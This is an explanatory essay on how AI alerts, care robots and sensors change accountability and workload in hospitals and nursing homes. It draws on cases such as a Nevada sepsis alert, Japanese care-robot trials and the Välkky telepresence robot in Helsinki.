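# How AI changes accountability between care staff and the people they care for

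## What does accountability mean in care, and what does an AI in between change?

Nurses, care workers and doctors are accountable for how they treat the people in their care. They answer to colleagues, employers, licensing boards and courts, as well as to patients, residents and families. Hospitals and nursing homes have now placed software, sensors and robots in many of these relationships. An AI intermediary is any such system that carries information, judgement or contact between a professional and the person served. Examples include a program that estimates a patient's risk of infection and a robot through which a distant doctor speaks. The professional still has to answer for the care, although part of the watching and judging now happens in a machine that she did not choose and often cannot question.

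These systems are already routine in some American hospitals. For *AI Comes for Nursing*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) held focus groups with nurses and combined the results with industry and news sources. They describe a night shift in which Susan, a fictional composite nurse, deals with at least eight kinds of AI. That number is an illustration, not an average. They also report that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

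### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Hilke Schellmann described one of his shifts in *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026). A few years earlier, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who directs the nursing on a shift, told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that her body could not clear that much fluid and her lungs might fill. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the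 instruction. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

An earlier news story, IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, gives a different ending, in which the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The alert, the instruction and the objection are the same in both versions. Both appear to rest on Hart's memory, and a hospital spokesperson declined to discuss any specific case with Scientific American. Neither article reports whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared. The alert may have been right about the infection and the standard treatment wrong for her kidneys. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists the alert's developer as unknown.

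### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled. People would have asked who was responsible, a word with several senses that apply to different people. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed: the flag, the protocol, the charge nurse's instruction and Hart's own act of giving the fluids. Role responsibility depends on each person's job. The charge nurse had to get urgent cases treated quickly, and Hart had to assess the patient in front of him.

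A person is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame them for it, and causing the outcome is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful whether they deserve blame. A nurse who started the fluids when the catheter lay hidden under a blanket would be in much the same position, but Hart had seen the catheter and would not have had that excuse.

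Legal responsibility depends on local rules. Under the 2019 text of Nevada's nursing regulations, published by the Nevada Legislature, a registered nurse must verify that an order is appropriate, properly authorised and free of documented contraindications. She may take orders only from a physician, physician assistant, dentist, podiatric physician or advanced practice nurse, and may refuse an order if she takes appropriate action to keep the patient safe. The list doesn't include software, or a charge nurse without one of those licences. The authority for the fluids would therefore have had to come from a prescriber who authorised the protocol, whom neither article identifies.

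Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe responsibility for AI as diffused, with several agents becoming plausible candidates at once for causal, moral or legal responsibility. Writers on AI often speak instead of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is left to answer. Diffusion fits the Henderson case better, since it has too many candidates, including the developer. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* closes with the proposal that clinicians and software developers share a duty of care to the patient and agree on how to divide it before anyone uses the system. Otherwise, on this argument, clinicians will probably carry an unjust share of the blame and become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", people blamed for a system they had little control over.

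### What makes a relation one of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a professional tribunal or a journalist. Bovens developed this definition for the study of European government, but it also applies well to hospitals.

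Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. A hospital that publishes a description of its sepsis model has informed the public, but nobody has held it to account until a specific body examines the model and questions the hospital.

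His definition concerns past conduct. On a ward, people also give accounts while they work. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) calls these accounts "situated". People give them when a colleague asks what they are doing, or when they expect the question, and fit them to the listener and the moment. Hart's objection was a situated account. The charge nurse found it insufficient, but the physician who overheard it acted on it.

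Procter and colleagues also borrow the sociologist Egon Bittner's phrase "gambits of compliance" for the ways people justify an action by appealing to what everyone in the organisation knows it wants. An alert with a protocol attached provides a ready-made justification of this kind. A nurse who gives the fluids can explain herself briefly, while one who withholds them has to argue quickly from the patient's physical condition, against a superior. This imbalance comes more from the hospital's decision to tie an order to the alert than from the software itself.

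The software cannot take the actor's place. It may display the readings that raised a score, but it has no obligation to anyone and cannot face consequences. Procter and colleagues describe AI in healthcare as supplying material for an account that the professional must still give, with her own trustworthiness at stake.

### The ordinary chain of accounts

A hospital nurse reports to the doctor what she has observed and what she has done about the doctor's orders. The doctor answers to the nurse, less formally, when she asks whether an order is safe. Both answer to their employer through their managers, and to a professional regulator, which judges individuals. Under *Provision 4* of the American Nurses Association's code of ethics, nurses are accountable for choices not to act as well as choices to act, and technologies are supplements to the nurse's knowledge, never replacements for it.

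Bovens uses "the problem of many eyes" to describe an actor who answers to several forums, each with its own standards. Hart's employer could have faulted him for leaving the protocol, and the State Board of Nursing could have faulted him for following it. State law gives him some protection. Under Nevada's *NRS 449.205*, a medical facility may not retaliate against a nurse who refuses conduct that would breach the duty to protect patients from harm, or who reports such concerns in good faith. But the definition of retaliation excludes reprimands, demotions and dismissals imposed in the normal course of employment or as a form of discipline. A dismissed nurse who relied on this law would have to argue that her dismissal fell outside that exception. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, has campaigned to protect members from discipline when they disregard automated advice,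 as IBJ reported.

The nurse's primary commitment is to the recipient of care, according to the ethics code reprinted in American Nurse, the association's journal. Yet the recipient is often the weakest forum. Bovens doubts whether clients and interest groups always count as full forums, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. A patient can ask, complain or sue, provided she knows there is something to ask about. Neither article on the Hart case mentions anyone telling the woman about the alert.

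Developers have joined the chain of accountability more recently. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, assigned distinct responsibilities for clinical AI to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. This division does not by itself give a nurse or patient anyone at the company to question. It also adds to what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to a result.

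The older rules for delegating care don't fit software well. A Nevada nurse who delegates care to another person is accountable for what that person does, and must first consider the person's training and demonstrated competence. When a nurse receives an alert from software, the hospital has chosen the system, and the nurse has rarely had the chance to assess how well it works.

### Where an AI can enter

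A risk score, such as the sepsis flag, comes between the patient's record and the professional who must decide what to do first. It is a form of decision support, which is software that gives a professional a score, warning or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In Henderson, though, the protocol left the professional little to decide. An image reader marks suspicious areas on a scan, so it comes in where a specialist has to justify a finding to colleagues. A sensor, which may be on the patient's chest, in a mattress or on a bedroom wall, takes over or adds to the work of watching the patient.

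Robots take part in the contact between care staff and the people they care for. A care robot helps with physical or social tasks, such as lifting a resident or leading an exercise class. A telepresence robot lets someone elsewhere, such as a doctor or nurse, see, speak and sometimes act in the room, so that they are present for some purposes but not others.

A patient-facing agent talks to the patient in place of staff. At Mount Sinai hospital in New York, an agent called Sofiya phones patients before heart procedures to give instructions and answer questions. The director of the unit told Scientific American that it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at the hospital, testified to the city council that nurses must still check its work. Both can be true, but the time nurses spend checking should be counted against the hours saved.

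In *Relational Ethics in AI-Mediated Healthcare* (2026), Dias Duran distinguishes the effects of AI systems on what patient and professional know, on how they meet, and on the feeling and care between them. One device can have all three effects. When a patient types symptoms into a triage program before seeing anyone, the program filters what the clinician learns and removes an occasion to examine the patient. Dias Duran argues that trust and responsibility, which used to rest with the professional, then spread across people and tools.

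### Tacit knowledge and relational duty

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in skilled action and perception but cannot fully state. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American about patients who simply did not seem right to her: "It could be just the way their skin looks or feels to me." Her hospital had tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing and sent alerts that she found vague. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying that the alerts gave no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe's explanation is that nurses caught the sickest patients' decline much faster. Hart's case is easier than hers in one respect, because he could point to a catheter and name the danger, which gave the physician something to act on. A nurse with only a feeling about a patient has less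 to offer when a colleague demands reasons, even if the feeling is sound.

A relational duty is a duty owed to a particular person because of a relationship with them, such as attention, presence or honesty. A sepsis protocol may serve patients well on average, but Hart owed something to this woman, whose kidneys made her an exception, and he could meet that duty only by looking at her. Dias Duran argues that such duties arise from the patient's vulnerability and the professional's greater knowledge and power, and that a seller does not owe a customer the same duty of care. She also distinguishes feeling cared for from being cared for. A gentle voice on the telephone may make a patient feel cared for even when nobody has taken on the duty to care for them.

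### Five questions, and the Hart case

Responsibility, accountability and relational duty come down to five practical questions about any AI intermediary.

| Accountability question | Answer in the Hart case |
|---|---|
| Who sees the AI's output? | The charge nurse saw it and turned it into an instruction. Neither article indicates that the patient knew of it. |
| Who can check it against the person? | Hart, once he had examined her. |
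| Who may act against it? | Hart could refuse the fluids. The physician could also order something else. |
| Who explains the result? | Hart had to explain his refusal on the spot. If he had complied and harm had followed, the hospital, the prescriber and both nurses would all have had explaining to do. |
| Who bears the consequences? | The patient, in her body. Hart risked his standing at work by refusing, and possibly his licence by complying. |

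The nurse who could check the alert lacked the authority to replace the treatment, and the physician who had it was there by luck. If the physician had been in another room, the woman's treatment would have depended on how long one nurse was willing to defy another. A formal right to refuse is less useful in an emergency if nobody nearby can prescribe.

### What ethnography can and cannot show

Schellmann's article is journalism based on interviews, and it records one person's memory of one incident. An ethnographer, who spends a long time observing and interviewing people where they work or live, would notice things that Hart may not have noticed or thought worth telling. Procter and colleagues describe their ethnography as the moment-by-moment description of work as people actually do it, whatever the official procedure. In breast screening, they recorded radiologists comparing two views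 of the same breast and measuring a feature with their fingers. Through small acts like these, radiologists turn an image into a finding that a colleague will accept.

The method is particularly useful for finding tasks that nobody assigned. Researchers use the term "repair work" for the often unrecorded work of fitting a new technology into existing routines, ranks and relationships. Nurses at Duke University Hospital did a lot of this work when they relayed warnings from an AI system called Sepsis Watch to busy doctors. A hospital's accounts would barely show it, because it isn't listed separately in anyone's job description.

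Observation in a few places cannot establish how common something is. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and that policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. An ethnographer could follow Mitchell's colleagues and see which patients they leave to answer an alert, but finding the true share of false alerts would require counting them across many shifts.

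Ethnography also cannot measure effects on health. To do that, researchers need to compare similar patients with and without the system, preferably assigned at random. University of Colorado Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* describes such a study of CONCERN, a warning system that draws on patterns in nurses' record-keeping. CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier, and the researchers linked it to better survival and shorter hospital stays. But researchers cannot tell from the survival figures whose working day changed to produce them.

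Field studies also become outdated. Some of the breast-screening research that Procter and colleagues use dates from the early 2000s, before today's AI. They respond to this objection by arguing that staff still need to justify decisions to colleagues, even when their tools change. The argument is convincing about that need but less so about how staff meet it, because a program that marks spots on an X-ray for a radiologist to consider gives her much more to observe and question than an agent that has already phoned the patient.

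## Do robots and sensors in nursing homes take work off care workers?

Japan may be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. Its government has subsidized the development of care robots since 2013, and some prefectures have helped nursing homes buy them since 2015, according to Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*. Machines that lift, watch or entertain residents are meant to save care workers time and protect their backs. Ethnographers who have observed these machines in individual homes mostly describe staff doing extra work to keep them useful. Economists who compare hundreds of homes find that those with robots employ more people and, on some estimates, have less trouble retaining staff.

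### Three robots on trial in one home

The anthropologist James Wright studied the makers and users of Japanese care robots between 2016 and 2020 for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He spent three months with the engineers who ran the government's Robot Care Project and seven months in a nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture that he calls Sakura. He watched the staff work before any robots arrived, then followed six-week trials of three machines. In her review of the book, Anne Allison describes the engineers' laboratory as a silent place where people broke care down into standard activities without asking care workers for their views.

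Sakura tried three robots that their backers expected to save staff time. Hug, a lifting robot, was meant to spare workers the lifting. Paro, a plush seal that responds to sound and touch, was meant to comfort and stimulate residents. Pepper, a humanoid that gestures, was meant to help with recreation.

Hug, a lifting robot, seemed to have the best case for taking work off care workers. A Sakura resident who needs lifting needs it eight times a day, according to Marshall's *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Allison reports 400 lifts a day, which makes sense for the whole home (eight lifts each for 50 residents) but not for one worker. Allison also reports that 58% of workers have back problems, while Marshall reports that 86% of the staff complain of back pain. Wright supports the higher figure in Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation between the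 two anthropologists, where he says that over 80% of Sakura's care workers reported back pain. The lower number may refer to a different group or a narrower question.

The staff nevertheless rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots. Before moving a resident, a worker had to move Hug, which was too big for some of the rooms and corridors. Hundt (2024) describes the resulting traffic jams in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* and adds that the robot's design did not allow for the variety of human bodies.

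Workers also objected to Hug on moral grounds. They told Wright they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said Hug moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Lifting at Sakura happened eight times a day and was a chance for jokes, gossip and small acts of help. With Hug, staff would still have moved residents safely, but would have lost much of the contact through which they gave each resident attention. Many liked the job despite the low pay because care at Sakura was slow and the place felt like a home.

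The robots created new work, because somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. The engineers left this work out of their list of tasks. Wright calls their outlook "algorithmic care", meaning that they saw care as a series of separate physical and verbal tasks, so each task a robot performed would be one fewer for the staff. Wright objects that tending the machines displaced the more skilled part of the job, which was talking to residents and building relationships with them.

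At the end of the trials the director, whom Wright calls Mr. K., decided that none of the robots had saved enough labour, and Sakura sent them back. Marshall notes that they were also expensive for a home that still needed all its staff. Sakura was open to other technology. It kept its records on iPads and later acquired robot vacuum cleaners, which took over a task the care workers were glad to give up.

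Six weeks is a short time to judge a lifting machine, since staff do most of their learning at the start. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites earlier work by the same team in which caregivers who used transfer equipment for a long time spoke to residents more often, and both smiled more. It also mentions reports that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic care equipment don't seem to use it effectively. Asking only current staff adds another bias, because it misses people who left partly because of back pain, some of whom might have welcomed Hug. In a government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 14.3% of those who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason.

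### Ito and the robot seal

Some residents were fonder of the robots than the staff were, especially of Paro, a robot seal. Wright describes Ito, a resident with dementia who loved animals and formed a strong bond with Paro. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the stimulation was good for her, but others worried that Paro was leading her to retreat into a world of her own.

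Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, admires the book but objects to its treatment of Ito. He thinks it records how she behaved and what the staff thought but hardly considers her point of view. She may have found the robot seal calming, as people in other studies did, or it may have given her an acceptable excuse to leave a noisy room. Hundt gives the example of a resident with undiagnosed autism, who may need time alone and find relief in an intense interest. Staff who took the robot away to make her socialise could harm her.

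Hundt never met Ito, and he accepts that the example may not fit any particular resident in the book. His argument gives good reason not to judge Paro by staff reactions alone, but it doesn't show that Paro helped Ito. It also reveals a gap in how Sakura reached its decision, because Mr. K. judged the robots by the labour they saved, which left out any attachment a resident had to one of them. Paro still wouldn't have saved labour if Sakura had considered residents' wishes, though. Hundt himself lists extra work for staff among the obstacles to using it, along with cost, stigma and the risk of infection.

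### Who makes a robot autonomous?

A robot with speech and face recognition did little better in a nursing home near Barcelona. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, Vallès-Peris and Domènech, 2026) followed the first seven weeks of a trial of Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, in the home's dining hall in spring 2023. Thirty women from the sections for more independent residents took part. Temi would remind them of mealtimes, give news and weather forecasts, make conversation and join the weekly music session.

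Roboticists call a machine autonomous when it can sense its surroundings, plan and act without outside control. At this home, people did a good deal of work to make the robot appear autonomous. Two roboticists spent most of an afternoon mapping the hall, marking obstacles and setting reference points. The tables and chairs then had to stay where they were, because even small changes could disrupt the robot's navigation. This was manageable only because residents had assigned seats and the day followed a fixed schedule.

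The roboticists came back only twice. The project had made a nurse responsible for monitoring Temi, but a caregiver did much of the daily work. She programmed lines of dialogue remotely during conversations, dealt with frequent glitches, encouraged residents to approach the robot and rephrased their questions for it. When she was busy with other duties, Temi stood idle for long periods. One morning she switched it on and left the room to see how it would work without her. A few minutes later a colleague called and asked her to turn it off, because it was following someone around and not responding to commands.

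The robot also got in the way of existing care. In the music session the organiser usually held residents' hands and moved them to the rhythm. With Temi there she had to stay beside the controls, so the home stopped using the robot in the session. Temi also handled conversation badly. Residents asked when they could go home, or whether Temi knew that they cared about it, and it could almost never answer. Sometimes it treated small talk as a request for emergency help. One resident complained that it "doesn't have time for chit-chat". Many did not want to discuss the robot with the ethnographer, because they thought it had nothing to do with them or feared sounding ignorant. Before long Temi was switched off at the back of the hall most of the time.

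This pilot tested one robot, and Ramirez-Nethersole and colleagues, who belonged to the project team, do not claim that their findings apply to others. They may understate the burden on staff, because the ethnographer often helped to operate the robot. Larger samples also provide some evidence of this burden. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a systematic review, describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which more effort spent keeping robots running was weakly associated with greater time pressure (standardised coefficient 0.16).

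### Most "robots" are monitors

Unlike Hug, Pepper and Temi, most of the devices that Japanese statistics count as care robots do not look like robots. Of the 857 nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues analysed for 2017, 14.9% had monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Transfer aids such as Hug were in 7.7% of the homes, and communication robots such as Paro were in 2.8%.

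Published adoption figures depend heavily on what people count and where. Wright's book puts adoption at about 10% in 2019. *Pumping Irony*, a column in Experience Life magazine about research by the economist Yong Suk Lee and his colleagues, puts it at almost three-quarters in 2022.

| Year | Share with a robot | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.6% | Nursing homes, any type of care robot |
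| 2017 | 26% | 857 nursing homes, any type of care robot |
| 2019 | About 10% | More than 9,000 eldercare facilities, any type of care robot |
| 2022 | Almost 75% | Nursing homes that answered Lee's survey; at least one transfer, mobility or monitoring robot, with bed pads and sensors included |

Nursing homes had already reached 26% two years before the 10% figure, so the 2019 study must have used a different population or definition. A different population is more likely. Japan's annual survey of care work, for example, covers residential homes but also home-care and day-care services, which have less use for bed monitors. The 2022 figure covers only nursing homes, counts bed pads, and comes from a sample that is not nationally representative. Even then, only about 26% of the homes had mobility robots, and a similar share had transfer robots.

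Some of the rise is probably real, because 43 of Japan's 47 prefectures were subsidising care robots by 2019. The rest is open to dispute because official definitions differ. Japan's health ministry counts robot technology that directly helps care workers or makes frail residents more independent. The economy ministry expects a robot to sense, decide and take physical action, and a bed pad that sends a message to a tablet meets the last condition only if "physical action" is interpreted loosely.

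Nursing homes also don't always use the robots they have. Wright thought actual use in 2019 was below 10%, and Marshall adds that fewer than half the care staff in homes with robots found them useful. In *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*, Vogt and König report that the facilities they visited in 2019 were introducing such devices only reluctantly.

### From doing rounds to answering alarms

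On a night round, a care worker has to visit each resident at a set time, whether or not anything has happened. She looks, listens and perhaps straightens a blanket. With a bed sensor, her duty is to respond to alerts, which software sends to a tablet when weight leaves the mattress and the signal crosses a limit that somebody has set. If alarms replace rounds, she visits only residents who have crossed a limit, and a woman who is frightened but lying still doesn't trigger an alert.

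Sensors also change how staff answer for their work. After a fall, a manager who relied on rounds would ask when someone last looked in, while a manager with a sensor system can check a log to see how many minutes after the alarm the worker arrived. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* (Berridge and Grigorovich, 2022) describes such systems in North American homes as monitoring workers as well as residents. Most of those workers are immigrant women or women from racial minorities, often with poor pay and insecure jobs, which makes it harder for them to dispute what a log appears to show.

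Chang and Wang (2026), in *Caregivers' Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes*, followed the introduction of a sensor system over six months in two homes, one urban and one rural. The system combined motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers, bed-exit alarms and microphones, with software designed to distinguish ordinary movement from danger. The researchers observed shifts and interviewed 30 frontline caregivers.

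False alarms were frequent at first. One caregiver spent two nights adjusting the mats for a resident with Parkinson's disease whose tremors kept setting them off, and she expected to have to readjust them if the resident's medication changed. Another did not believe the claim of zero false alarms and tested fall detection by dropping a weighted pillow from different heights. In the rural home, a junior caregiver and her colleague divided the manual room checks and the record-keeping between them while the system was unreliable. After two weeks of stable running they still did both, in case a resident fell and no alarm sounded, so answering alarms was added to their rounds.

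Over time the caregivers made the system more useful. They lengthened the interval between motion alerts from 15 to 30 minutes during breakfast and bathing, when staff were in the room anyway. They often suspended the bed-exit alarm for residents who wandered at night and checked on them in person, in one woman's case because pacing was how she coped. One shift cared most about preventing falls and the other about protecting sleep, and they argued for weeks before agreeing on separate settings. Junior staff more often made up for the system's failures with manual checks, while experienced colleagues could more easily get the procedures changed.

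Several of these adjustments carried a risk for the person who made them. One caregiver switched off a voice-activated alert because it made a resident uneasy, then worried that someone would notice and ask about it. She may well have judged the resident's interests correctly, but if the resident had fallen, she would have had to explain why the alert was off. In the urban home, caregivers decided to keep the software's recommendations out of their care logs after one of them objected to a computer influencing how many visits a resident received. This protected their own judgement, but it could also make it harder for a family or an inspector to discover later that staff had gone against the software's advice. One family had already read the alert log as proof that staff were missing residents' calls.

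These homes were probably better suited to the system than most. The researchers found them through a sensor company, other homes had declined to take part, and both were demonstration sites whose caregivers were required to have at least a college degree. Chang and Wang did not time the work, so their study shows that the system created new tasks but not whether it saved more time than it took.

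Rubini and Miele's conference paper *Caring for intelligent machines* describes Ancelia, an AI system used for night monitoring in a dementia unit. Care workers kept adjusting its alarm limits to reduce false triggers and to allow for how independent each resident was. They also turned a mobile tablet into a fixed workstation, since physical care takes both hands. When the digital infrastructure failed, they went back to watching the corridor themselves. This is the kind of repair work that Duke's nurses did for Sepsis Watch, and the unit could not do without it. Staff also still need to know how to monitor residents without the system.

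Other evidence suggests that monitors can save time. *Application Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Care*, a review of earlier research, describes a system for residents with dementia that cut the time nurses spent on monitoring from more than 150 minutes a day to about 90. The number of nurses working at the same time also fell, so part of the gain may have gone to the home rather than the nurses. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often. Managers, who do not have to answer the alarms, were more positive. In the economists' own 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress, though the two surveys asked different questions.

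### What happens to staffing across many homes

Nursing homes with robots tend to be larger and are more likely to have a human resources manager, among other differences, so a simple comparison could credit the robots with the results of good management. In their 2026 study, Eggleston and colleagues address this problem by using differences in subsidies between prefectures. Each prefecture planned how many robots to subsidise, from none to slightly more than one per nursing home, and typically paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). A home in a generous prefecture was therefore more likely to have a robot for reasons unrelated to how well it was run. The economists measure how strongly the subsidy plans predicted robot adoption, and then how staffing varied with predicted adoption alone.

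This is an instrumental variable design, which is valid only if the subsidy plans affected staffing solely through robots. Nobody can prove that from the data, but the study finds that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets.

By this method, adopting robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall. All the growth was among non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. Adoption also made a home about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

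These effects are very large, given that a home counts as an adopter if it has even one robot. The average home had 42 care workers, so an increase of 28% means about 12 more people. When the economists compare homes directly, with the same controls but without the subsidy method, adopters have only about 4% more care workers, which could be due to chance, and report almost the same difficulty in keeping staff as other homes. The economists argue that homes with hiring problems are keener to buy robots, which hides the benefit in a direct comparison. This is plausible, but the headline figures then depend almost entirely on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots.

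The survey did not record working hours either. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers, its headcount rises although residents may get no more care, and Eggleston and colleagues leave open whether care time per resident went up or down. They had no direct measure of residents' health and inferred from the nurse numbers and easier retention that quality had probably not suffered. The title of Stanford's own summary, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* (Shorenstein APARC), claims more certainty about quality than the data support. A working-paper version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which the economists took as a sign of a lighter burden.

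Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, did measure quality. They surveyed Japanese homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, and compared changes in robots with changes in staffing and care. The staffing effects were much smaller. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they report that a 10% increase in robots was associated with a 0.24% increase in employees. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with 3% more care staff, or about 1.2 people. Staff also left less often.

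Residents in homes with more robots had fewer bed sores, and staff restrained them less, especially where the robots were monitors. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by a technology-policy think tank, reports 26% fewer bed sores, 7% fewer falls at night and 3% fewer full-time care workers. The link with restraints makes sense, since staff have less reason to tie a resident to her bed if an alarm tells them when she leaves it. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail residents attempted more than they safely could. All these figures are correlations from a period that included the pandemic, and homes that were improving for other reasons may have been more likely to buy robots.

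### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

The same device can add work in one home and save it in another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose night staff make three rounds of 40 beds and spend two minutes at each bed, or 240 minutes in all. Sensors let them drop two rounds, which saves 160 minutes. Answering 30 alarms at three minutes each and spending half an hour on settings and faults takes 120 minutes, so they save 40 minutes overall. If false alarms raise the number of alarms to 60, the staff lose 50 minutes instead. If they don't trust the sensors and keep all three rounds, as the two caregivers in rural China did, even 30 alarms add two hours to the night. An ethnographer in one home sees one of these outcomes, while an economist studying many homes sees something closer to an average.

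The homes in that average are also partly self-selected. Sakura sent its robots back, so it would probably report in a survey that it had none, and its wasted effort would not count against robots. Ethnographers, however, often arrive when a machine is new, while staff are still learning to use it and its faults are at their worst.

The two groups of researchers also measure different things. A rise in staff numbers doesn't show that each worker has less to do, because a home might need extra people partly to look after the robots. Lower turnover is better evidence of an easier job, although pay and management affect it too. Lee and colleagues go further and conclude that robots moved care workers' effort towards tasks that need a human touch, but Wright saw the reverse at Sakura. Lee and colleagues based their conclusion on survey answers about the share of each task that robots performed.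 The survey asked about lifting, mobility and communication, so it could easily have missed the time workers spent fetching Hug from another room.

Even where robots ease staffing overall, they may do so by changing who is on duty. In Japan, the added staff were on flexible contracts, and Experience Life describes a shift towards fewer experienced full-time workers. In the Chinese homes, it was experienced caregivers who could get alarm procedures changed, and caregivers had learned which residents paced at night because it calmed them. A part-timer who answers a bed alarm may not know that a resident paces to calm herself, and may lead her back to bed.

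## What happens to the relationship with patients when contact goes through a robot?

Unlike Hug, which lifted residents, and the bed sensors, which monitored them, some robots are used for contact or company. A nurse can use a telepresence robot to talk to a patient from another room, and a son can use one to visit his mother from his desk. A robot cat or dog offers company without a person at the other end. Whether the patient gains or loses depends largely on what the robot replaces, which may be a nurse at the bedside, a phone call or nothing.

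### A nurse in a headset

In May 2023, Laakso Hospital in Helsinki began testing Välkky, a humanoid robot built by the British company Touchlab, on a ward for people recovering from strokes. A nurse controlled the robot, which made no decisions about care. She sat in a special chair, sometimes well away from the patient, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed her the robot's surroundings. She moved the robot with joysticks, and its head turned when she turned hers.

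*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* (Nettleton, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes how the staff's expectations changed during the trial. The researchers watched training sessions on an empty practice ward and on the working one. They held three focus groups with nurses in May, when training had just begun. In August they interviewed six nurses who had operated the robot, two managers and one patient. Their ethical approval did not allow them to interview doctors.

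The nurses were proud to be the first to try the robot, Välkky, and hoped it would take over boring or physically heavy work. After using it on the ward, some could not see what it was good for. The hospital's network made things worse, because whenever the signal dropped, Välkky slowed down or stopped and the trainers had to restart it. The nursing director had asked repeatedly whether the network was ready, but the project team arrived to find no dedicated connection.

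The robot also interrupted the nurses' relationship with the patient, and a better network would not have fixed this. One operator said that having to concentrate on the camera view and the robot's surroundings distracted him from the patient. Another held out her arm to show how she would put it round a patient's shoulders, and said the robot could not give that kind of support. A third said it could not touch anyone delicately enough. Wright's care workers had similar objections to Hug, but they still stood next to the resident when they used it. Välkky's operators saw and talked to the patient remotely, and driving the robot took much of their attention.

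In *Striving for Presence on a Hospital Ward*, Dolezal, Atkin and Brown (2026) use the same trial to introduce the idea of "experiential care infrastructures". They extend a hospital's infrastructure beyond beds, wiring and records to include the felt side of nursing, such as knowing where a sound came from or sensing how firmly a hand is pressing. Nurses rely on this without noticing it and seldom put it into words, but they can become aware of it when they work through a robot and lose it. One nurse operating Välkky could hear the motors in the robot's head through the headset and could not tell where noises on the ward were coming from. Finding the source meant turning the robot's head to look, which made the motors louder. In *The Phenomenology of Telepresence and Re-embodiment*, Dolezal (2009) had argued that people feel present in a distant place only when the equipment recedes from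 their awareness, which was hardly possible for this nurse with the motors so audible.

The engineers fixed some of these faults quickly. Most operators felt sick in the headset until the engineers adjusted it. Touchlab's laboratory in Britain had a digital twin (a computer model) of Välkky, which let the engineers make changes overnight. The nurses were impressed, and they and the patients grew fond of Välkky, but their fondness doesn't show that the robot had become useful in caring for anyone.

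Nettleton and colleagues argue that researchers should stop judging such robots by how well they imitate a nurse, because human contact is not always best. Their example is a focus group that discussed whether a robot could change a catheter. One nurse found the idea frightening because a robot doesn't understand pain or anxiety. Another wondered whether some patients might prefer a robot for something so intimate. Some patients probably would, but Välkky would be a poor choice for them because a nurse would still be watching through its cameras, and the patient would have less idea where she was looking.

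### Two verdicts on one trial

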